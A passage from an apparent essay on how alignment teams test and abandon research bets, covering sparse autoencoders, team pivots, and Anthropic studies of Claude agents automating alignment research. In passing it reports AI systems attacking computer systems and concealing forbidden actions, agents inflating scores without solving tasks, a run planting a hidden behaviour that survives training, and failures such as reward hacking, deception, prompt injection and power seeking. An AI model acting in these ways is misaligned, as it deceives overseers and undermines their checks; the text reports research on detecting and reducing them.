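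However, the exchange was between two well-staffed teams working on the same method, and Google DeepMind's team was following up suggestions that Anthropic thought might help. It is much harder to find a team that read about a failure and decided not to start a project, since people rarely announce what they didn't do, though somebody could ask them. A note can be worth writing even if it only occasionally has this effect. Suppose a warning saves a team half of a two-week pilot, or five working days. A note that takes a day to write then saves as much time as it took, on average, if one in five such notes prevents a repeated pilot. If it takes two hours, one in twenty is enough.

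## What alignment teams did with their large bets

A few alignment teams have explained at length why they stopped work they had pursued for a year or more. The fullest account comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for much of 2024 and largely put them aside in March 2025.

### Why teams invested in sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, which its layers change step by step. In Gemma 2 9B, the open model that Google DeepMind used for its main test, the list has 3,584 entries. Interpretability researchers want to know which concepts such a list contains. They first hoped to learn this from single neurons, the model's smallest computing units, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. According to Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the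 most famous of these was in an image model and responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated how well they could explain the neurons of a small language model, and the median score was 0 out of 14.

The leading explanation was superposition. A list of 3,584 numbers has room for only 3,584 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model could therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons, as long as it used only a few at a time. Each neuron would play a small part in many concepts, so looking at neurons one by one would reveal little.

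SAEs were meant to undo this packing. If *x* is the model's list of numbers, the autoencoder computes a longer list

*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

and tries to rebuild the original from it as *x̂* = *Df* + *c*. Researchers adjust *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make this total as small as possible:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the copy. The second penalises active entries of *f*, so most of them are zero for any given text. *λ* sets the trade-off between an accurate copy and few active entries. Researchers call each entry a latent, and ideally each one responds to a single concept, such as a question mark or a particular city.

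Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no labeled data, so an SAE might reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic published encouraging results on a small model in October 2023, and by mid-2024 both Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs with millions of latents on their own large models. Some researchers hoped eventually to list everything a model represents and check the list for anything dangerous.

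### The test on harmful prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs were getting closer to being useful. They reasoned that a method that would one day help with ambitious tasks should already do something that existing methods couldn't. They wanted a task that they could score objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and that ought to favour SAEs. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts, even when the user had added a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's safety training).

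The rival method was a linear probe, a very simple classifier. It multiplies each number in *x* by a weight, adds the results, and labels the prompt harmful if the total passes a threshold. Researchers set the weights using labeled examples. An SAE probe works the same way but uses only a few latents, sometimes just one.

The team expected that on familiar kinds of prompts, the linear probe would outperform a probe that relied on a few meaningful latents. But the linear probe had thousands of weights, so it could also learn spurious correlations in the training data. The other probe was less able to learn these, so the team predicted that it would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

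The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and kept another 1,014 of the same kind for checking. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and some harmless prompts that sounded toxic. The team also made some harmful prompts harmless by adding an instruction to do something innocent with the text, such as counting the words in the training set or finding synonyms in the unfamiliar set. A probe that only recognised dangerous words would misclassify these prompts.

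The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5. SAE probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but their scores fell more than the linear probe's on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. The best single latent came close to the linear probe only in some cases.

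Smith and colleagues wondered whether their SAEs were to blame, since they had trained them on ordinary text and not on a chatbot's conversations. Training on conversations helped, but the SAE probes still didn't catch up. The team also gave a linear probe the SAE's copy, *x̂*, in place of the original numbers. This table shows how much the probe's performance fell:

| SAE that made the copy | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
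|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on conversations | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The copies lost almost none of what mattered for familiar prompts, but 16 to 27 times as much of what mattered for unfamiliar ones. A team that had tested only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the problem.

SAEs did help prepare the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such clues, which also stopped the linear probe from learning them, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. But other researchers had found similar clues without SAEs, by looking at the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

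### From one result to a change of plan

Smith and colleagues found their results disheartening but did not think those results alone justified a change of direction. Other groups were reporting similar failures. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on many datasets and found that the SAE probes rarely did better, except when many labels were wrong or perhaps when there was little data. Apollo Research found that linear probes were better than SAEs at detecting deception. Two other groups got poor results using SAEs to remove knowledge from a model or to steer its behaviour. Anthropic's researchers reported that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biological misuse because they could combine evidence from the whole prompt, but Kantamneni and colleagues showed that another kind of probe could do this about as well.

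Nanda said that all of this together changed his mind. SAEs had also missed some concepts and responded unreliably to others, and most of their successes were in narrow or contrived settings. He thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them. Team members disagreed about how much the harmful-prompt test should count.

The team gave SAEs a lower priority, at least in the short term, without ruling out a return. It turned to other questions, such as how one version of a model differs from another and how models reason at length. In December 2025, Google DeepMind said that in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, the team had learned little about whether SAEs could do what it hoped, because it had tracked copying accuracy instead of success on practical tasks. The team's advice on proxy tasks and two-week time-boxes partly reflects this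 experience. Ngo's objection was to the practical approach the team adopted afterwards.

### Did the test ask the right question?

Marks, an Anthropic researcher who works on interpretability, thought the team had misread its own result. He said that even if an SAE split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. He also objected to counting linear probes as interpretability when researchers use them only to classify prompts. If such probes beat SAEs, he saw that as a reason to think less of interpretability in general rather than of SAEs in particular.

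Marks had in mind a different kind of task, in which a classifier is trained to guess people's professions from their biographies, but everyone in one profession in the training data is a woman and everyone in the other is a man. The classifier may learn to recognise gender instead of profession. A researcher who can identify the latents for gender can switch them off, even without any data that separates the two. His group had done this successfully. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks took this to mean that the task was easier than he had thought, but not that the argument was wrong. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability.

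Smith and colleagues conceded part of this, writing that they were no longer sure even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Nanda still counted the result against SAEs, because people want to detect harmful intent and the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The test is good evidence that SAEs were poorly suited to this task, but much weaker evidence about how well they describe a model.

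SAEs have a better record at discovery. Google DeepMind credits them with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with helping to uncover a model's hidden goal. Anthropic ran the hidden-goal experiment, in which three of the four teams found the goal, and SAEs were among the methods that worked. But Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well, so the researchers may have needed SAEs less than they first thought.

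*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some important parts, such as the directions of the latents, fixed at random values. The random versions did nearly as well, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily the latents could be explained, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's behaviour. On artificial data where the correct concepts were known, SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation but found only 9% of the concepts. So an SAE can copy a model's activity fairly well while getting most of the concepts wrong, which is a serious problem for the measure that Google DeepMind's team had spent 2024 improving. However, the random versions did learn their remaining parts from data, and none of these scores measures how often an SAE leads a researcher to something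 new.

### What a team could have learned in 2024

Seventeen months passed between Anthropic's 2023 paper and Google DeepMind's decision, but some of the bad news about SAEs was available well before that decision. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that when researchers replaced a model's activity at one layer with the best available SAE's reconstruction, the model usually performed only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He suggested that many people had missed this because of how papers reported their scores.

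Suppose a language model's loss, an error score that is lower for better models, is 2.0. Suppose also that it rises to 12.0 when researchers blank out one layer's activity, but only to 2.3 when they replace it with the SAE's copy. The SAE has avoided 9.7 of the 10 points of damage, so a paper could report that it recovers 97% of the loss. But according to Chinchilla, a published formula that relates loss to training compute, training a model to a loss of 2.3 takes only about an eightieth of the compute needed to reach 2.0. Leo Gao, replying to Bushnaq, agreed that comparing with a blanked-out layer gives misleadingly large numbers.

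Nanda also broadly agreed with Bushnaq but guessed that SAEs could be useful despite poor copying. Nanda added that nobody knew how to evaluate them. This was reasonable, but only a test on a practical task could have settled the question. The team could probably have run a rough version of its harmful-prompt test about a year before it published the real one. Linear probes were an old technique, public collections of harmful prompts existed by early 2024, and the team was already training SAEs.

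If SAEs had lost to simple probes in an early test, that should not have ended the project, because nobody could have told whether better SAEs would fix the problem. Even in 2025, Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to distinguish fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and a fairly small change to SAE training had recently made a substantial difference to two known flaws. An early test would mainly have given the team a better score to improve. The team would have spent 2024 finding out why SAEs lost, and might have fixed them or given up on them sooner.

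Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers should have examined an even earlier assumption. He helped find the circuit, or group of connected neurons, that introduced superposition to the field in 2020. An image model seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now believes he and his colleagues misinterpreted the circuit, and he knows of no second published example with the right structure. He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

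He reports something similar for modern language models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also describes neurons as sparse and predictable. It reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity in one type of model raises its loss by only 2.9%, a finding highlighted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

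If this is right, researchers built SAEs to untangle something that was mostly not tangled. But Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, so the company has a commercial interest in the claim. Researchers in 2023 also had weaker tools and different models, but they could have looked for a second example of the circuit before dozens of people organised their work around the first.

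### Anthropic's interpretability team

Anthropic's interpretability team made a longer bet, with the main aim of understanding neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. More of its work now addresses problems where it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

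Lindsey's reasons mostly concern changes in the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If developers can learn less from what models write, they have more reason to study their internal workings. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Someone has to investigate why, and the team now spends a good deal of its time doing so.

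The team kept part of its old agenda. Alongside the practical work, Lindsey lists basic research on how models think and how the effects of training generalise. The team is also trying to describe models at several levels of detail, not only through their smallest parts. It still uses SAEs, which Anthropic's June 2026 research notes describe as valuable. But it now tests some new methods on practical tasks from the start. When Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in words, it gave them to AI agents investigating the model with the hidden goal, and the agents became better at finding the cause of its misbehaviour.

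The old programme had lasted four or five years. In a 2021 passage quoted by testingthewaters, Anthropic's researchers hoped to reverse-engineer models to explain current safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models. The new priorities are still close to that purpose. The main change is that the team no longer treats complete understanding as the usual way to achieve it.

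The team could not have predicted most of these developments from an early pilot, because they depended on models that did not yet exist. But it could have checked every year or so whether its partial understanding was already helping anyone with a safety problem. It had some evidence that it was in 2025, when Lindsey's group used quick methods to help audit Claude Sonnet 4.5. That audit was rather like a pilot for the new approach, even if nobody planned it as one. The shift is weak evidence that the long programme was a mistake, because the team's skills and tools came partly from that programme.

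### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and have it do much of the remaining work.

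The team had some early results. In December 2023 it used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, much better than its supervisor. The team also trained SAEs on GPT-4. Gao, who led that project, is still trying to understand smaller models completely.

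OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into its four-year plan, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. No experiment had shown that the plan was wrong. Leike said he had for some time disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20%. The company said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

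This case provides hardly any evidence about whether ambitious alignment research works, because the team lost its support before anyone could judge the research. The team could have tested that support early by agreeing on how much computing it would receive each quarter and checking after three months whether it had arrived. If it hadn't, the leaders could have scaled back the plan or argued for the missing computing while they still had most of their staff. A missed delivery might not have changed OpenAI's mind, but it would have been a clearer warning than a series of refused requests. Anyone who promises four years to a team inside a company has at least as much reason to worry about losing support as about choosing the wrong idea.

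### Redwood Research's first two projects

Redwood Research began its first large project in 2021 to find out whether adversarial training could make a system extremely reliable. In adversarial training, people look for a system's failures and developers train it on what they find. The researchers chose an artificial task in which a language model continued stories and a second model had to reject every continuation where somebody got hurt.

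*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) reported that the training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool Redwood had built to help them and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. A determined person could still beat the filter in under an hour, which is far from extreme reliability. Redwood later acknowledged, in a note added to its first write-up, that the tone had been too positive for such weak results.

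The first bet took about a year, and the result of its main measurement was part of the reason it ended. The team could probably have run a quicker test. People had to label the examples because it is often debatable whether a passage describes an injury. With a rule that a program could check, such as never mentioning a certain object, the team could have run many rounds of attack and retraining in a few weeks and seen how quickly failures became rarer. The result might not have carried over to a fuzzier rule, but if the attackers had kept finding failures easily, the team would have had a good reason to improve the method before hiring contractors.

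Redwood's second bet was on interpretability. In 2022 its researchers published an explanation of how a small model picks the right name to finish a sentence. The explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, and Gao later used it as a comparison for his own work. The researchers also developed a stricter way to test such explanations. They took all the model activity that should not matter if the explanation is right, replaced it with activity from other texts, and checked whether the model still behaved the same way. Many plausible explanations do badly on tests like this.

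By the end of 2023, Redwood had moved mainly to AI control, and some of its staff were arguing publicly that existing explanations left too much of a model's behaviour unexplained to be relied on for safety. The team could hardly have reached that view much sooner, because it first had to build the test, which a group starting now could apply in its first week. Some of Redwood's earlier work was still useful after the change, since control research also involves experiments in which people try to beat a safety measure.

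### The changes nobody publishes

A commenter who thanked Nanda for explaining Google DeepMind's change of course wrote that "Most people pivot quietly." The teams described here are large or well known, and they could admit a mistake without much harm or, in OpenAI's case, could not hide what had happened. A fellow whose project fails has much less reason to write about it. A team whose bet is going well also has no change to announce. Work on training from human feedback, for example, took months to show results, and nobody wrote an essay about deciding to continue it. Someone who reads only the published accounts would therefore conclude that large bets usually end in disappointment.

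The accounts also come from people who knew the outcomes. They can easily name an early test that would have given the right answer, but the team would have found it much harder to pick that test out of the dozens it could have run at the time.

A researcher could get a fairer sample by starting from a list made before the results were known, such as the 2025 *Shallow Review*. In 2028, the researcher could ask the people behind every agenda in it whether they had continued, what evidence changed their minds, and when they first had it.

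## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

A few weeks of staff time is enough for four or five pilots, but AI agents can run hundreds if a computer can score the results. Anthropic published two studies of this in 2026, with its Claude models as the researchers. The studies show what very cheap pilots can achieve on problems with a clear score, and how quickly agents settle on the same few ideas.

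### A strong student with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on in 2023. The problem is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which stands in for human supervisors. The strong model in this study was about eight times the size of the weak one, and its main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better.

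The researchers scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

(student's performance − teacher's performance) / (performance with true labels − teacher's performance)

In a made-up example, the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on true labels. If the student is right 65% of the time when trained on the teacher's labels, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with true labels.

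Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five more days. They worked for 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including computing. Each agent had its own workspace, where it proposed ideas, ran experiments and analysed the results. The agents shared findings and code with one another, and sent their predictions to a separate server that returned a score.

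The setup of the comparison favours the agents. They started with working code for the methods the two people had tuned, and they could get a score as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. The best method's true score is probably below 0.97, though it would have to be far below to change the ranking.

Several ideas worked even though the researchers had expected them to fail. For example, one agent kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the student grouped similar texts, and scored 0.75. This supports the argument that people can't rank ideas well before testing them, but the researchers didn't publish a list of their predictions, so readers can't tell how often those predictions were wrong.

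### Different starting points

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example received. They also ran a second team of nine without directions. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the undirected agents all quickly settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as much as the two people.

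To measure variety, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of method, such as self-training (where a model learns from its own predictions), combining several models, or filtering the data. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of active agents working in family *i*. If all nine agents are in one family, *H* is 0 bits. If six are in one and three in another, it is about 0.9, and if they are in nine different families, it is about 3.2. The undirected team's entropy soon collapsed as its agents crowded into self-training and a few other families, while the directed team stayed spread out.

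The undirected agents behaved much like Kitcher's chemists, who all choose the method they agree is best. Copies of one model are even more likely to agree than people are, but a sentence of vague guidance was enough to make them choose different approaches. However, the researchers compared only one team of each kind, so some of the difference in scores may be due to chance.

### Room to plan

The study's other lessons about organising research come from trial runs during development, which the researchers did not repeat at full scale. In some of these runs, agents had to follow a fixed sequence: propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a brief check, train the model in full and analyse the results. They did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow. When an idea depended on a doubtful assumption, agents following the sequence went on to full training anyway. Agents that could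 plan for themselves designed a quick, small experiment to test the assumption, and trained in full only if it held. Steinhardt recommends that human researchers also run such tests first.

The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. This produced much worse results than vague directions, partly because the pool contained too many ideas of the same few kinds. More rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. The other reason was that many of the ideas sounded principled but did not work, and agents that had committed to them spent computing time that they would otherwise have moved elsewhere after the first bad result.

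Wen and colleagues also argue against dropping ideas on their scores alone. If a method scores below zero because its training became unstable, a rule based only on scores might eliminate the whole direction, whereas an agent that reads the training logs could find the fault, change a setting and run the method again. They expect this to rescue some good ideas, but they describe it as something agents can do and don't count how often it happened. It is also easier for agents than for people, because agents can read the logs of every failed run with little effort. A second pilot after a failure is usually a poor use of a researcher's two weeks, but it may be worthwhile when an agent can diagnose the failure in minutes.

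### What carried over to other problems

The researchers took two of the methods that agents had found on the chat task and applied them to checking answers in mathematics and computer code. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where its score was still double the best that people had reached. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's own guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

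They then took a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect their way of extracting the model's own preferences was too simple, and they tested only one idea, so the trial doesn't show that such methods can't work on large models. But the agents had found methods that exploited particular features of the small models and datasets they worked with, and those features may be missing elsewhere.

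In the worked model's terms, the agents' pilots were highly informative about the score on the same task but much less so about what would help another model. Agents in both of Anthropic's studies also sometimes raised their scores without solving the task.

### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published in August), covered more problems and included more checks on new data. The team chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure and asked agents to train each one out of a small open model.

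Four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of existing methods. Five others, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on the same failure. Each one read the survey and the other agents' results, proposed a method and described it in a short paper. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model. Another copy of Claude checked the code for rule-breaking, and the agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model and posted the result to all five agents. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

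The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five tests. The method's score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a poor result on any one test lowers it sharply. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three tests scores 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

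| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the chosen method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
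| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each agent used about $4 of model time per hour, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960. They typically tried about 150 methods, so each pilot cost around $6 plus half an hour of processor time.

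For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and were paid $150 an hour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, according to Anthropic, the six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average. But the people never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them. The agents also benefited from luck in the scoring. Even if 150 methods were equally good, noise alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above their average. Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result mostly shows how much a researcher loses by having only one attempt.

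The checks on new data went better than in April. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained model in nearly all audits, in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested.

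Using several tests at once seems to have mattered. When one team worked on a single test of prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test and 69% on one it had not seen. But the method closed only 2% on a third test and made the model worse on a fourth. The researchers then ran three teams on jailbreaks, each with a different single test. Every team improved on its own test, but on average almost none of the improvement carried over to other tests.

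The check for damage to other abilities was fairly weak, because a method could pass unless it lowered the score for following instructions by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The chosen methods lowered that score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A later version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a narrower title and describes general capability as "largely" preserved. Neither version includes a test of whether the improvements survive a long period of further training on other tasks.

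In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This is far better than April's 0.5 points, but Sonnet 5 was working to improve the same audit, and the released model's training had to address many problems besides these ten.

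### Variety that did not last

The August study also returned to April's question about starting points, with less encouraging results. On jailbreaks, the researchers compared three kinds of five-agent team, running each kind seven times. The teams received either no human ideas, one idea for all the agents to share, or a different idea for each agent. Giving each agent a different idea made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. Within about 20 methods the difference was gone, and all three kinds of team ended near 0.4 bits. Their scores were too close to tell apart.

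This is stronger evidence than April's single pair of teams, but it doesn't directly contradict April's result. The April agents received open-ended directions, while the August agents received finished proposals and permission to abandon them. Since the extra variety disappeared early, the experiment can't show what would have happened if that variety had lasted.

Agents also converged on similar methods for most of the other failures. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from a 2023 paper, and on power seeking, 95% used one general type of training. Chen and colleagues found no link across the ten failures between how widely the agents searched and how well they scored. On two failures, the agents converged on one type of training but switched about halfway through to another that was by then working better.

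The researchers also tried to force originality by having a model reject any proposal it classified as too predictable. On sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34%, but this was misleading because the winning method did worse in the audits than the one from the ordinary search. On power seeking, the score stayed at 41%, but the audit results were much better.

Hiding agents' results from one another would be one way to keep them apart. In single runs on sycophancy, agents closed 17% of the gap without shared results and 23% with them. This is weak evidence, but it agrees with Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, in which restricting communication usually did more harm than good.

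Other groups have found that agents narrow their search on different kinds of problem. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated research ideas with human papers in the same areas and found that the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out. Using several language models would probably not remove the difference, because different models often produced similar ideas. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes how agents that repeatedly edit code to improve a score come to rely on a few changes that reliably raise it, whether or not those changes improve the system.

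Agents that narrow their search don't always settle on similar solutions, though. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight runs began with the same model and code, and each settled in its own region of possible solutions. Their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and large gaps remained even after much more computing. A team that ran only one agent for longer could have been stuck at 68.3 without knowing that a higher score was possible. On a problem like that, several separate runs use the budget better than one long run.

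### When more attempts stopped helping

The August study includes some evidence on how long such a search should last. For deception and prompt injection, the researchers took four methods from different points in the ranking and audited each 100 times. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
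| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement on the audits came from getting to the middle of the ranking. Above that, the agents kept raising their test scores, but the audit results barely changed. Chen and colleagues caution that this result covers only four methods on each of two failures, and that the small models may have had no more room to improve. If the result holds more widely, a team should stop such a search while test scores are still rising and spend the remaining time on better tests.

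The researchers also ran two week-long searches, each with 12 agents trying to reduce ten failures at once in a larger model. In one, the best method appeared on the third or fourth day, and the last 80 hours and 112 submissions produced nothing better. In the other, the best score was 18.3 after three days but rose to 21.6 on the last day. Ending both searches after four days would not have changed the first one's best result, but it would probably have lost part of the second one's gain. Even with hundreds of recorded attempts, the researchers could not have told from a day or two without progress which search would improve no further.

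### A record of every failure

Agents also remove one obstacle to sharing negative results, which is the time it takes to write them up. Their logs record everything they try, including bad settings and promising ideas that failed. Wen and colleagues suggest that later researchers could search these logs to avoid repeating failures, and that developers could use them to train better agents.

The August study added a safeguard similar to a registered report. Each agent had to describe its method and reasons before training the model, and could not change the description after seeing the score. The resulting list of 1,601 methods lets anyone count how many attempts a success required, which readers of informal research updates usually can't do.

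In April's trial runs, agents made better use of the recorded findings when all of them were copied into their own workspaces than when they had to search a database. Browsing let them find results they would not have known to look for.

People have found such logs harder to use. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, describes three of its own experiments in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each run used four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. The agents' language became harder to follow as a run went on. One submission's title included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". The team also found that researchers tended to look for what they already expected. One of them had dismissed an entire run that, on closer inspection, contained stretches of real work. A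 reader suggested that agents submit written instructions instead of finished solutions. A second agent would carry out the instructions, so they would need to be clear enough for a person to follow as well.

A complete record can also be misleading. In the April study, reinforcement learning methods mostly failed, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on larger models. Someone who found thirty such failures in a log could easily conclude that the idea was hopeless, even if all thirty had failed because the student model was too small.

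### Questions without a score

Both of Anthropic's studies used problems where a program could score the agents' work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much alignment research is not like this. Results from less structured experiments have been much more mixed.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave agents two open-ended questions from papers that were not yet public. One asked how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model time, plus computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper on the same question. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, handled all the engineering, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out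 of 6.

The agents' main mistake was to stop exploring too soon. The one studying personas planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but it saw some positive results from the first and ended its exploration after five hours without testing the others. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, rejected them within ten hours after small, unreliable tests, and moved on to weaker ones. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after that, even though AI reviewers kept criticising the work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

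Critics of short pilots warn about this pattern. The instructions told the agents to spend longer exploring, so a fixed minimum period was not enough to prevent it. The evidence covers only two questions, and the graders had answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same problems, but developers have since released stronger models.

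Arcadia Impact had one success with an open-ended task, in which agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training would not remove it. Because the official test was so easy that the first attempts got top marks, the agents made up harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. The team considers this by far its most successful run, and a repeat went much the same way. In another experiment, agents had to gather evidence for an essay that an AI judge scored. The essay had hardly changed after about 150 submissions, and a rerun with a different Claude model made little difference. The agents may do better when they can't simply chase a score, but one successful task is not enough to establish that.

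Some groups use agents alongside people instead. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how people and agents create new benchmarks together, and found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. The August study found no benefit from human ideas, but its agents already had the benchmarks and only needed to raise the scores. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar describe agents at Google DeepMind that compare a model before and after a change and quickly tell safety researchers how its behaviour differs. Several of the company's alignment projects have already used them. The researchers still choose the project, and the agents shorten the wait for each pilot's result.

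## Whether AI can choose and check projects as cheaply as it runs them

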